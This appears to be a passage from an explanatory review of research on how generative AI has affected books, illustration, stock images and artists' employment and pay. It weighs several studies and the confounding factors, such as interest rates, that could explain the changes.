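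The average new book attracted fewer readers than before. The 100 most-read new books in each category and month were no better than their predecessors, but the next thousand were better. The latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) reports that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases and accounted for the fall in the average. Most of the gap in readership between books with and without AI text exists because authors who use AI tend to attract fewer readers anyway.

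Readers gained little from the use of AI in books. Reimers and Waldfogel first calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. In a later version of the paper they put the 2025 gain at 7 percent, and in the latest they call it modest. Aguiar and Waldfogel found large gains from lower entry costs in music, but self-publishing had opened the book market to rejected authors years before ChatGPT, so there were probably fewer good manuscripts left unpublished.

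Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who had published before language models arrived, because those authors released more books and kept up their AI-free output. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less reassuring results for revenue in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran an AI-text detector over 14,419 self-published novels released since January 2023 and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half.

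Much of that fall would have happened without AI. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so every title was new in the first quarter, while most were old by 2026. If 100 novels came out every quarter, each earning $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one, then in the 13th quarter 13 times as many titles would be selling as in the first, but revenue would be only 3.4 times as high, even though new books would still earn as much as they did at the start.

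Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books over the same sales period, from pre-orders to 90 days after release, which avoids the problem. Revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven genres and rose 35 percent in the eighth, which covers fantasy and horror, where AI text had spread latest and least. But genres differ in other ways, and revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell. Both studies could be right if established novelists are publishing more books and earning less from each.

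### Attention

People can make pictures and stories faster, but audiences don't have more time to spend on them. Kim and colleagues found that after NovelAI launched, each illustration on Pixiv drew fewer bookmarks than comics did. Illustrators earn nothing from bookmarks, but they rely on viewers' attention to sell subscriptions and commissions.

Of the novels, 20 percent had substantial AI text (more than a quarter of the book), but these accounted for only 12 percent of sales. By spring 2026 their share of current sales had reached about 20 percent. AI-free novels had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets members borrow any title in it, so each new book competes for the same readers.

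Some producers publish many works and let readers choose among them. One romance author reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. Fifteen novels with substantial AI-generated text each made over $220,000 in a year.

The limit is looser for pictures that people need for a purpose. Total sales on the stock-image site rose 82 percent, probably because a buyer who wants a picture of a frustrated woman at a petrol pump is more likely to find one when there are more pictures to search. Extra works seem to lose value more slowly when they fill a gap in something else, such as an article, than when people consume them for their own sake.

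### Jobs and pay outside the platforms

Freelance sites and stock libraries are a small part of creative work. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) uses US government figures for 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, also by Makridis, lists some of the scores, which range from 0.70 for composers to 0.04 for dancers, with special effects artists and animators at 0.54.

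Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. Only some versions of the analysis show slower employment growth in these occupations in 2023. The result holds for payroll jobs and in a household survey that includes the self-employed.

The scores are based on language models, though, so they may rank illustrators and photographers inaccurately. The figures also cover only people who still work as artists, so average pay among illustrators can hold steady or even rise if the lowest-paid illustrators move to other jobs. The data end in 2024, before OpenAI released its first GPT Image model.

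Artists in occupations exposed to generative AI worked longer hours from 2022 to 2024 without a lasting increase in pay. If hours rose 5 percent and yearly earnings stayed the same, pay per hour would be almost 5 percent lower. Makridis suggests in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that more iteration and experimenting could explain the longer hours, which would be a rebound effect that lowers artists' hourly pay. But hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

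Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, found that employment in US film, sound recording, publishing and broadcasting fell after late 2022, while employment in other industries rose on average. They say they can't attribute this to AI. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, for example, lasted 148 days and may have reduced employment. The figures exclude design studios because the statistics group them with law firms and consultants.

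Surveys of working artists have measured AI use more than income. In Gallup's workforce panel, about one in four employees in artistic jobs used AI frequently, mostly to generate ideas and do small tasks, compared with one in five workers overall. The panel surveys employees, so it misses many freelancers. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors by BookBub, a book-marketing service, 45 percent used AI and 48 percent neither used it nor planned to. Almost all respondents had begun publishing by 2023, so the survey included few of the newcomers responsible for much of the surge in books.

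### What else changed in 2022

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a month before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and took them above 5 percent by mid-2023. Businesses that were cutting their marketing would have ordered fewer logos and illustrations even without AI image generators. Comparing designers with another group, such as bookkeepers, removes the effect of a slump only if it hits both groups equally, and a slump in advertising probably hurts designers more.

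| Study | Exposed work | Comparison | Effect on exposed work | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues, 2021 to 2023 | Image-creation posts | Posts for less exposed jobs | −17% | Interest rates, advertising budgets |
| Hui and colleagues, 2022 to 2023 | Design, image and art freelancers | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% | The same, and only a few months of earlier data |
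| Goldberg and Lam, from 2022 | Ordinary stock pictures | Branded and editorial pictures | Non-AI sales −28% | Sellers moving to branded pictures |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 to 2023 | Illustrators on Pixiv | Comic artists on Pixiv | Uploads −10.1% | Protest against AI |
| Lin, from November 2022 | Digital artists on DeviantArt | Craft artists on DeviantArt | Works published −21% | The site's training-data policy |

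The stock-image and Pixiv results are hard to attribute to the economy, because each study compared groups on the same site at the same time and the effects appeared where AI images did. The freelance results are less certain, although interest rates had stopped rising long before 2025 and illustration was still losing ground on Upwork in 2026.

### How large is the displacement?

Those who expect large losses can argue that the early estimates are a minimum, because nearly all of them come from the weakest generators ever sold. In Goldberg and Lam's study, human sellers lost over a quarter of their sales to AI images from the first years after 2022. Comics on Pixiv were hurt less because generators of the time couldn't draw the same character consistently, and that protection will last only until generators can. Experience didn't protect freelancers, and the data undercount people who quit.

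Skeptics of the claim that better generators destroy demand for designers can point to Upwork, where design work had not collapsed by 2026. Its share fell by about 1 percent in a year while models improved sharply, and video work grew. Earnings across the arts had not fallen by 2024, and fewer uploads do not necessarily mean lower income. Stock pictures and genre novels are also among the most interchangeable creative products, so losses in those markets may be a poor guide to demand for work commissioned by a particular client.

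The second case is stronger for commissioned design, and the first is stronger for stock images, where newcomers using AI replaced sellers who didn't use it. The book data look more like extra output at lower pay per title. For illustrators, the evidence leans towards loss, since their share of freelance posts has fallen, their audience on Pixiv has shrunk, and few of them have adopted the tool that competes with their work. However, nobody has yet measured their total annual earnings.
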